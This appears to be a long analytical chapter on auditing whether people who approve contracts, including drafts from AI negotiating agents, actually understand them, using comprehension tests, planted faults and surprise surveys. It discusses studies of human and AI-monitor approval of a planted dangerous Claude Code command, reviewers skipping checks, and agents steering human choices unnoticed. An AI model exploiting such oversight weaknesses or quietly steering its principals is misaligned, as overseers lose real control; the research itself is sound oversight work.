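If approval depends on the terms, people who understand them should sometimes decide differently from people who don't. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) compared these two groups directly in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They asked 293 American parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app, showed them its privacy policy in one of six formats, and then asked six questions about it. Parents passed if they answered at least five correctly.

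Only 70 parents passed on the first attempt. In three of the formats, parents who failed could try again, and 29 more passed. At the end, 85% of all the parents said they understood the policy.

In the other three formats, parents could consent whatever their score. Those who failed consented at almost the same rate (107 of 110, or 97.3%) as those who passed (31 of 32, or 96.9%).

The experiment can't establish that all these parents were rubber stamps, because everyone saw the same policy, and a well-informed parent might accept it. To find out whether understanding mattered, researchers would have to show some parents a much worse policy. If consent then fell among those who passed the quiz but not among those who failed, understanding would be having some effect on consent. The request was also imaginary, and more than three-quarters of the people who started the study dropped out, mostly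 near the beginning.

### How far guessing gets you

Someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a manager knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Then:

score = k + (1 − k)/4

If she scores 70%, k is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. This correction assumes that every option looks equally plausible to her when she guesses. If two of the four are obviously wrong, she guesses between the other two and is right half the time. A score of 70% then means she knew only (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%, of the answers.

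People are more likely to pass by guessing when they can retake the test. On a test of five four-option questions with a pass mark of four, a random guesser gets exactly four right with a probability of 15/1,024 and all five with a probability of 1/1,024, so the chance of passing is 1.6%. The chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0156)¹⁰, or about 15%. If two options in each question are obviously wrong, the chance is 19% on the first attempt and 87% within ten.

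Reusing the questions makes it even easier to pass without reading the contract. If the software shows which answers were wrong, a manager can keep the right ones and try a different option for each of the others, so she will have all five right by the fourth attempt at the latest.

Some parents in the study by Ma and colleagues had probably guessed. Before the second try, the researchers told parents which questions they had got wrong, but parents still gave wrong answers to some questions they had first answered correctly. This happened with about 20% of those questions in the format where it was least common.

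### Helping people pass

British firms that sell cryptoassets must check that new customers know enough to understand the risks, and must turn away those who don't. The firms write the tests themselves and earn nothing from a customer who fails. The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes what the regulator found when it inspected a sample of these firms.

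Some tests contained clearly implausible wrong answers. In others, "all of the above" was correct wherever it appeared, or the correct answer was always much longer than the others. Some firms gave customers points for saying they knew a lot. Others taught the answers within the questions, or reused questions with the options in a different order. Most told customers only whether they had passed, which stops them from eliminating wrong answers one by one. All of them locked customers out for at least 24 hours after two or more failures in a row, as the rules require, but some then allowed unlimited attempts, so the lock-out delayed repeated guessing without making it less likely to succeed.

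Most firms also let customers pass with one or more wrong answers. That can be reasonable, but on a five-question test, a manager who correctly answers questions about price, quantity, delivery and payment scores 80% without knowing that the indexation clause exists. The FCA recommends "key" questions that people must get right to pass. An audit could similarly report separately how often managers understood the one or two terms that could have changed the decision.

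A high average may also just mean that the questions were easy. Participants in *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, averaged 6.81 out of 8, but nobody had established what score on that test counts as adequate understanding. A quick check is to give the questions to people who haven't seen the document, because they will also score high if the questions are easy.

Testing the manager on her contracts may be more reliable than asking her boss whether she knows them. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes good and bad practices in complex ETP sales* (2026) reports on firms selling complex exchange-traded investments. Firms that relied on a relationship manager's view of what a customer knew were more likely to reach wrong conclusions than those that asked the customer direct yes-or-no questions. However, someone who guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right.

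Reviewers can study for the test instead of reading the contract carefully. If auditors always ask about price, quantity, delivery and payment, reviewers will learn to note those terms and ignore the rest. Colleagues can pass on last week's questions, and an AI assistant can answer for anyone who takes the test alone at a screen. It helps if the auditor asks the questions in person, varies the topics, and has no stake in how many deals go through.

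### Trusted advisers and people who cannot refuse

A manager may have good reason to approve a contract she doesn't understand if a company lawyer has read it and told her it is sound. She might score 20% on a test of its terms while the company is well protected. *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* makes the bolder argument that research in medical emergencies, when patients have little chance to absorb an explanation, may be ethical even if they don't understand it. When someone relies on an adviser, the auditor should ask the adviser the questions about the contract. The manager should still be able to say who checked the draft, what they checked and whose interests they serve.

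Some people who rely on an adviser could not answer that. *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* found that some patients in a randomised trial believed their doctors would choose their treatment, although it was assigned by chance. One professional recalled patients agreeing to take part and then asking, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" These patients may have been right to trust their doctors, but they misunderstood what the doctors would do for them.

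Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers, many of whom had loans that cost significantly more than they believed or contained restrictions they didn't know about. Some had relied on a loan officer or broker to explain the terms. Others had spent a lot of time comparing offers and still misunderstood the terms, so the interviews don't show that relying on an adviser is worse than reading alone. But a broker may earn a fee only if the borrower signs, and a manager who relies on the negotiating agent's own summary faces a similar conflict of interest.

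Conversely, a ratifier can understand everything and still be unable to refuse. Tam and colleagues found that participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could decline or withdraw. They suggest that some may not dare to, for fear of their doctor's disapproval. In one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 10% of patients thought their doctor would mind if they dropped out, and in another, 10% admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. Understanding the consent form perfectly would not have made it easier for these patients to refuse.

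Comprehension tests can't measure power, but they can include a question about what would happen after a refusal. Over a third of trial participants did not know whether they could get other treatment if they withdrew, so they could not have judged the consequences of refusing. An auditor could ask the purchasing manager how soon another supplier could deliver cartons, and then check her answer. If she wrongly believes that the plant would run out on Friday, she may approve a bad draft that she was free to reject. If she is right, she already understands her position, and finding a second supplier would help the company more than informing her better.

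## Experiments with planted faults

A purchasing manager who can answer every question about a contract might still approve a bad one. The log can't show whether she would, because nobody knows which of its drafts were bad. Her company can test this more directly by giving her drafts with deliberate faults. If an auditor adds a ruinous cancellation fee to 20 drafts over a year and she sends back 14 of them, her catch rate for that kind of fault is 14/20, or 70%. The company can calculate this without estimating a base rate or re-reading the drafts she approved.

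The auditor also has to record how many sound drafts the approver sends back, to get her false-alarm rate. Someone with authority must agree beforehand that the company would refuse the draft with the planted fault. Otherwise, she may approve it because the added term is tolerable.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment of this kind with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The dangerous command never ran, even if they approved it.

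Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
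| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column is relevant to any company that has a manager review what an automatic check lets through. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the check, or about 5%, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A reviewer who saw only those commands might be less tired and catch more, but the experiment did not test that.

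Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, rejecting about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If the late commands went mostly to people who had clicked quickly through their first 50 requests, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

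The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who thinks a command can't damage anything important has little reason to refuse it. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and it is impossible to tell from the study which effect was stronger.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, their responsiveness was zero. That seems unlikely, because Claude Code's ordinary users refuse only 3% of requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the users' false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. If the testers' rate was similar, their responsiveness was roughly 11 percentage points, but the two groups are different people doing different work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code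 auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

The company also had an interest in the result. It had designed the automated check that it was comparing with people, and it published the study while making that check the default for many customers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour. He noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

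Data from real work supports the same conclusion as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

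### From commands to agreements

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single actions. A negotiated draft resembles a plan in some ways, since drafts arrive less often than single actions do and one decision covers many details. Some people who approve commands with little scrutiny may therefore review agreements properly.

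The 39% may include rejections of good plans, so it is not a catch rate. A user may reject a good plan because it reminded her of something she would rather do, and rejecting it takes little more than typing a sentence. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The 3% figure leaves out many routine requests, because by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. To compare the two kinds of review, Anthropic would have to plant a bad plan.

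Agreements also make some faults harder to catch. A dangerous command fits in a line or two, but the carton contract's indexation clause is on page 22 and looks like ordinary legal prose. A buyer who approves sixty small orders a day is probably more like the testers than a director who signs one five-year supply deal. For the director, 13.6% could be far too low because she pays more attention, or too high because the faults in her contract are better hidden.

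### Fictional bombs and rare targets

Airports already plant faults routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require airports to use this software, which helps them identify security officers who miss too many threats. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), an officer who spots the image learns immediately that it was fictional, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

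Real bombs are so rare that an officer may never see one, and people are bad at finding things they seldom see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Other researchers have since found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which trained radiologists and American airport screeners were susceptible too. One explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind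 wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

If the effect extends to contracts, a manager whose AI agent usually brings back good drafts will miss a larger share of the bad ones. An auditor who plants faults in half of the test drafts would then overestimate the share of faults the manager catches in normal work.

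### Failing to see a fault and failing to act on it

A manager can miss a bad draft because she can't tell it from a good one, or because it looks a little odd to her but not odd enough to refuse. Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which measures the two causes separately.

Suppose every draft gives the manager some level of suspicion. The levels for sound drafts form a bell curve around a low average, and those for bad drafts form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). It is zero if she can't tell bad drafts from sound ones. Her criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she starts to refuse drafts, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means she leans towards approving.

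Both follow from her catch rate and false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose the manager refuses 14 of 20 spoiled drafts and 8 of 80 sound ones. Her catch rate of 70% has a z of 0.52, and her false-alarm rate of 10% has a z of −1.28. So d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or 1.8, and c is −½ × (0.52 − 1.28), or about 0.4.

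Suppose the drafts improve, and after months without a bad one she needs more suspicion before she objects. Her c rises to 1.0 while d′ stays at 1.8. Her catch rate falls to 46% and her false-alarm rate to 3%, so her responsiveness drops from 60 percentage points to 43. She still recognises faults as well as before, but a company that looked only at the catch rate might send her on a course in contract law. It would do better to tell her that it prefers a few more needless queries to missed faults.

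Experiments suggest that rarity causes this second kind of failure. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 on a standardised scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. All the experiments involved searching images, so contract reviewers might not shift by the same amount.

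Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A company that tells its managers after each approval that the deal went well could make them less alert in the same way.

A common adjustment to d′ can make a manager who rubber-stamps every draft seem slightly able to tell spoiled drafts from sound ones. The formula has no finite answer when a rate is 0% or 100%, so researchers often replace 0% with 1/(2N), where N is the number of drafts of that kind. A manager who approved all 20 spoiled drafts and all 80 sound ones would get adjusted rejection rates of 2.5% and 0.6%, and a d′ of about 0.5, so the company should also look at the raw counts.

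### Planted faults make people look harder

Regular tests also change how well reviewers perform. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. In some sessions, they mixed in 50 extra displays, some or all of which contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays too, and false alarms stayed rare.

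In a second experiment, with 160 students, the target could be a T or an O. Students who saw only one of these letters in the extra displays got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, and did not inspect more items overall.

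A company that plants only price errors may therefore train its managers to study the price. Their catch rate will look excellent, and they will become more likely to catch real price errors, but they will be no more likely to notice a problem with the indexation clause on page 22. The auditor can reduce this problem by varying the faults and reporting the catch rate for each kind.

Planting faults often is useful for keeping managers alert, but it makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to how alert they would be otherwise. An auditor who wants to measure their usual alertness has to plant faults rarely and wait longer for enough results.

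### Reviewers who expect good drafts

A reviewer's expectations can also come from what someone tells her about the drafter. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested the effect of telling reviewers a false error rate, but the reviewers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, not people. They checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the original accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief.

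According to the instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error meant losing 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contained an error. When Lijo told reviewers the true error rate, they mostly checked everything or nothing. Three in four checked nothing when the rate was 2%, and all of them checked every line when it was 10% or higher. This resembles the sudden switch in the earlier example of the $50 contract check.

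Lijo then gave reviewers 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, but told them it was 3%. In 29 of the 40 reviews, they looked up nothing. A wrong figure got through in nine briefs (22.5%). Twelve briefs were faulty, so reviewers caught 25% of the errors, down from 100% when they knew the true rate. Given their costs, skipping the check was the right decision at any error rate below 4.5%, so it was reasonable given the 3% they had been told.

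The reviewers were no more willing to accept errors they saw. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Lijo also told reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

This was a small study of one model, whose instructions spelled out the costs, and Lijo writes that it provides no direct evidence about people. It is most relevant to companies that use one AI system to review another's drafts. It also suggests a hypothesis that human managers might catch fewer faults if a supplier claims its negotiating agent is right 97% of the time, even if they would recognise every fault they looked at. A company could test this without lying to anyone by showing the agent's real error record to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers.

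### When the agent recommends the wrong answer

A manager often receives a recommendation along with the draft, so an auditor can plant bad advice as well as bad terms. Psychologists use the term automation bias for trusting an automated recommendation over contrary evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings in 79.7% of cases when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%.

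Other experiments find much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The tasks and scoring differ too much to compare these figures with the radiologists' results, but the rejections of correct advice show why a test needs sound recommendations as well as bad ones.

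The effort required to object can also affect the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra work. Approving a contract may take one click, while refusing it may mean filling in a form and explaining the delay to the factory. If so, an auditor who lets managers object with one click during the test would not be measuring their vigilance under their usual working conditions.

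### Choices with no wrong answer

Many contract terms are trade-offs with no right answer. A company might reasonably choose a lower price with payment in 30 days or a higher one with payment in 90. A researcher can't plant a fault in such a choice, but can still find out whether the human or the agent is making it by randomly varying what the agent recommends.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, did this with 50 specialists in causal inference. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code estimating whether an advice programme for farms had worked, and then recommended expanding or ending it. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the participants did not know it had been chosen at random.

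Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if the agent had no influence. The four coin flips on method were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. More than half of the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

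The specialists were not necessarily rubber-stamping. Both options were reasonable, so a specialist with no strong preference lost little by taking the agent's suggestion, and might have rejected a bad one. The study was small and came from Anthropic's own researchers. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

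The result is more worrying for negotiation than for a single analysis, because small concessions add up. If an agent tends slightly to give way on payment terms and the manager follows its recommendations 86% of the time, the agent will largely determine the company's payment terms, even if she never approves a draft that an auditor would call bad. A company can use the same design with two drafts it would be equally happy to sign, recommending one at random and counting how often the manager chooses the recommended draft.

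### How many faults are enough?

A manager who catches 14 of 20 planted faults has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The manager may be missing anywhere from about one in eight such faults to just over half. Narrowing the margin to about 10 points either way would take roughly 80 planted faults.

Small samples make rankings and pass marks unreliable too. If a colleague catches 10 of 20, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three even if the two managers were equally good. If the company requires 14 out of 20, a manager whose true catch rate is 75% will fail about one time in five, so failing is a poor basis for remedial training, let alone dismissal.

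A perfect score on a small number of tests is also weak evidence of a low miss rate. Lijo uses a standard rule: after k tests with no misses, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/k. A manager would have to catch 29 faults in a row to support the claim that she misses fewer than 10%, and 59 in a row for fewer than 5%. If the 20 faults are split evenly among four kinds, there are only five of each. A manager who catches all five hidden price clauses could still miss 45% of such clauses in the long run.

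Companies sign too few major agreements for this kind of testing. A company that signs 12 large contracts a year and plants faults in three of the drafts would need almost seven years to test 20 drafts. By then, it would probably have replaced the software and perhaps the manager.

The company can get more results by pooling its reviewers. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command, and because there were more than 1,000 testers, the average is precise, at about 12% to 16%. But one command per person is almost no evidence about any particular tester, so the company can use pooled results to judge whether its review process works but not whether an individual manager reviews well.

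An organization can also plant faults in copies of old contracts and give them to managers as an exercise. This is safe and can produce 80 results in a few weeks, but managers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, so their scores estimate the best they can do. Planting a few faults in live drafts and pooling the results across managers can show how far everyday review falls short of that.

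### Recognisable plants and leaked tests

A planted fault is no use if the reviewer can tell it is planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the fictional threats used at airports look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. A clause that a lawyer adds to an AI-written contract may stand out by its style. It will also be missing from the negotiation record, so a manager could find every planted clause by automatically comparing the contract with the record. The same comparison would miss the supplier's indexation clause, because the agents did agree to it. To hide the planted clauses from this comparison, the auditor also has to alter the manager's copy of the record.

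Whoever chooses the faults can decide the result. In Lijo's experiment, reviewers caught 89% of the wrong figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of fault. A department can plant obvious faults if it wants a good score, or obscure ones if it wants to replace its managers with software. Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the faults, and can start from those the company discovered only after signing.

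News of a test also spreads. If one manager learns on Monday that an odd cancellation fee was planted, her colleagues may all be looking for cancellation fees by Tuesday. A jump in the catch rate between the first day and the second may mean that word got out. The company can tell staff that it runs tests, as airport screeners are told, but keep the timing and the type of fault secret. Managers might respond by refusing anything unusual, but that would show up as a higher false-alarm rate.

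The most serious risk is that a false term gets outside the company. Anthropic avoided the equivalent problem by changing only the words that testers saw. A company can similarly alter only the manager's copy, block the signature if she approves it, and then ask her to approve the real contract. If she catches the fault, her objections should go first to a colleague who knows about the test. Otherwise she might phone the carton supplier to complain about a clause it never wrote. She would then have accused the supplier of sneaking in terms, and the supplier may wonder what else in the company's paperwork is false.

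Writing a plausible fault might take a lawyer an hour, and reading the spoiled draft might take the manager forty minutes, so 20 such drafts would take about 33 hours of work. Managers may also resent a company that tries to trick them, particularly if it uses the scores to punish people. Some ratifiers can't be tested this way at all. Union officers can't put a fictional pay deal to thousands of members to see whether they would vote it down, and directors can't announce a fake merger.

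## Surveys of surprise after approval

Even when nobody can plant a fault, an auditor can ask people what they think they agreed to and check their answers against the contract. A union member who votes for a pay deal has some idea of what it will pay her next year, and the sauce company has some idea of what cartons will cost it in April. The surprise rate measures how often such beliefs are wrong. Unlike comprehension scores, which test the person who approved the draft, it concerns the principal, who may never have seen it.

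The surprise rate depends heavily on what the auditor divides by. Suppose a company approves 100 agreements with ten important terms each, and it misunderstands 30 of those 1,000 terms, spread across 20 agreements. Over the next year, events trigger 200 of the terms, as when a late delivery incurs a penalty. The company had misunderstood 12 of those 200.

| Denominator | Calculation | Surprise rate |
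| --- | --- | --- |
| Per agreement | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Per term | 30 / 1,000 | 3% |
| Per term that took effect | 12 / 200 | 6% |

A software vendor could honestly advertise a surprise rate of 3% while a critic publishes 20%, depending on whether they calculate it per agreement, per term, or per term that took effect. The rate per agreement tends to rise with contract length because longer contracts have more terms to be wrong about. An auditor can lower the rate per term by asking about things everyone knows, such as the company's own delivery address. The rate per term that took effect comes closest to measuring harm, but those terms aren't a random sample. The supplier decides when to invoke many of them, and it has little reason to invoke a clause that would cost it money.

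### Why complaints undercount surprise

Complaints are easier to count because no one has to run a survey, but they can undercount misunderstandings. Suppose a company misunderstands 30 of the terms it approved and 12 of those take effect. If it notices six and complains about three, the complaint count is a tenth of the number of misunderstandings.

Most of the gap comes from the 18 misunderstood terms that never came into play. For example, people who misunderstand a cancellation fee aren't surprised by it until they try to cancel. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) gives an example from adjustable-rate mortgages in the United States. Research by Brian Bucks and Karen Pence found that 40% of borrowers with these loans believed their rate could rise by at most one percentage point at each adjustment. According to lenders, fewer than 2% of the loans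 had a cap that low. If the two figures describe similar loans, at least 38% of borrowers were wrong, but they had no reason to complain until their rate rose by more than a point in one adjustment.

Other terms take effect without anyone noticing. The clerk who pays an invoice may never have seen the contract, and so may not notice that the carton price has gone up by half a cent. People overlook even terms in their favour. The software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering a reward to people who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before a user claimed the reward, which was $1,000.

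People who notice an unexpected clause after signing may see little point in complaining. As Ayres and Schwartz explain, contract law generally presumes that people who sign a document have read, understood and agreed to it, unless someone defrauded them. A purchasing manager has another reason to keep quiet, because complaining about a clause on page 22 means admitting that she missed it.

### A market without sign-off

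In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week and then asked the employees how they felt about the results. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers in the San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat software without going back to the volunteers for approval.

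The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one version, in which everyone had Opus, led to real exchanges, but participants didn't know which until they finished the survey. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

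People did better with the stronger model, Opus, than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high because they cover only completed sales, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining.

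Participants' ratings barely reflected this. They scored each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. They also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

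These results leave open whether people can tell the difference. A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance if people had no preference, but it is also compatible with a substantial preference for Opus, since the 95% confidence interval for the share preferring it runs from about 41% to 78%. The fairness averages may also hide unfair deals, because one that seems unfair to the buyer and one that seems unfair to the seller can average out to 4. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

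Even so, the experiment is good evidence that satisfaction and silence do not show that an agent served its principal well. The surprise rate could miss the same problem. Someone who sold a bike for $38 knew the price, so every term of the deal matched what he believed, but he couldn't see that another agent would have got $65. A company could find such losses by running a second agent on the same negotiation and comparing the results.

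Project Deal can't show whether ratification would have helped, because nobody ratified anything. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had, and he would probably have rejected that purchase immediately. It is much less clear whether the bike's owner would have refused $38. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, bargaining with small sums from their employer, so they may have been unusually forgiving. Anthropic could test whether approval helps by repeating the experiment and having a randomly chosen half of the participants approve or reject each deal their agents make.

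### Ratings at the time and regret afterwards

People may like what an AI system does for them until they see the consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a typical case of distorted action, Claude writes a message to the user's former partner and the user sends it unchanged. Like a manager who approves an agent's draft, the user lets someone else's wording go out in her name.

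The researchers analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

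The low ratings from users who had acted are less informative than they look. Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so the low ratings are unsurprising. The users with false beliefs are more relevant to ratification. Most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret, which suggests that they were satisfied because they hadn't discovered the problem. A principal who has misunderstood a contract may be satisfied for the same reason.

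In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the researchers found signs of distorted action in 0.018% and of newly adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 270 and 720 conversations. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to the same conversation and say so. They also don't measure how often people regret contracts, because few of the conversations are likely to have involved one. An AI model classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may be unrepresentative, since they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad.

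### Surveying what people think they signed

If complaints and ratings miss so much, someone has to ask people directly. Ayres and Schwartz propose that American law require large companies to survey their customers. They accept that almost nobody reads consumer contracts, but point out that people learn about terms in other ways, such as from past purchases and from friends. Someone buying a new car knows that the warranty will expire, even if she hasn't read it. Making her read about that would waste attention she could give to terms she doesn't expect.

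Term optimism is customers' mistaken belief that a contract is more favourable to them than it is. In a 1989 Roper survey of 1,484 adults, most people failed to recognise that standard home insurance excluded floods, earthquakes and mudslides. People also made the opposite mistake, as 54% believed that it excluded riots, which it covered.

Sellers have a reason to correct buyers who think a contract is worse than it is, but not buyers who think it is better. An insurer will want to tell customers that a policy covers riots, because those who don't know may not buy it. Customers who wrongly believe that it covers floods are already willing to buy. Similarly, a carton supplier would be happy to point out a generous payment period that the manager had missed, but not the indexation clause.

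Under the proposal, companies with more than 500 employees or more than $20 million in annual retail sales would survey a sample of their customers. If significantly more than half expected a term to be better than it was, the company could enforce that term only if it appeared in a standard warning box and the customer separately agreed to it. The company would also have to test whether most people who read the box understood it. Terms that people expected would be binding even in the small print, and companies could not put them in the box.

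To try out their method, Ayres and Schwartz asked 242 people 25 questions about Facebook's terms of service in late 2012 and early 2013. When asked whether Facebook could use someone's name and photo in an advertisement for a pizza chain whose page she had "liked", 54% correctly answered that it could. By Ayres and Schwartz's standard, four of the 25 terms needed a warning. They present the survey as a demonstration, not as evidence about Facebook's users, because more than half of the participants had ties to Yale University.

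People who skip contracts may skip warning boxes too. Ayres and Schwartz respond that people read when it is worth the effort, and that a short box in a familiar format takes much less effort than a contract. This is plausible, but their survey did not test whether anyone would read such a box or change their mind because of it. The study of software shoppers gives some reason to doubt that they would, since displaying licences more prominently made almost no difference to how many people opened them.

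Companies could also choose questions that make a term sound harmless. "Have you given the website permission to use any photographs that you upload?" will get different answers than a question about selling pictures of you and your friends for funeral home advertisements. Ayres and Schwartz would let rivals and consumer groups submit surveys too, so a company that asked soft questions would risk having a competitor ask harder ones. They answer the complaint that surveys are expensive by arguing that one survey can cover many contracts, because companies use similar clauses.

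Requiring a statistically significant majority creates another loophole, because a small survey is less likely to detect a majority that exists. If 60% of customers are wrong about a clause, a survey of 50 people has only about a one-in-three chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that most customers are wrong. A survey of 1,000 would almost always show it. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum sample size.

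A majority rule also leaves some people unprotected. If 45% of customers misunderstood a clause, it would still bind all of them, with no warning. Ayres and Schwartz accept this because they treat a representative customer's expectations as sufficient for everyone's consent. That may be a reasonable compromise for a seller with millions of customers, but a company checking its own contracts doesn't need it, because it can compare each contract with what it believed about that contract.

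### Surprises at the closing table

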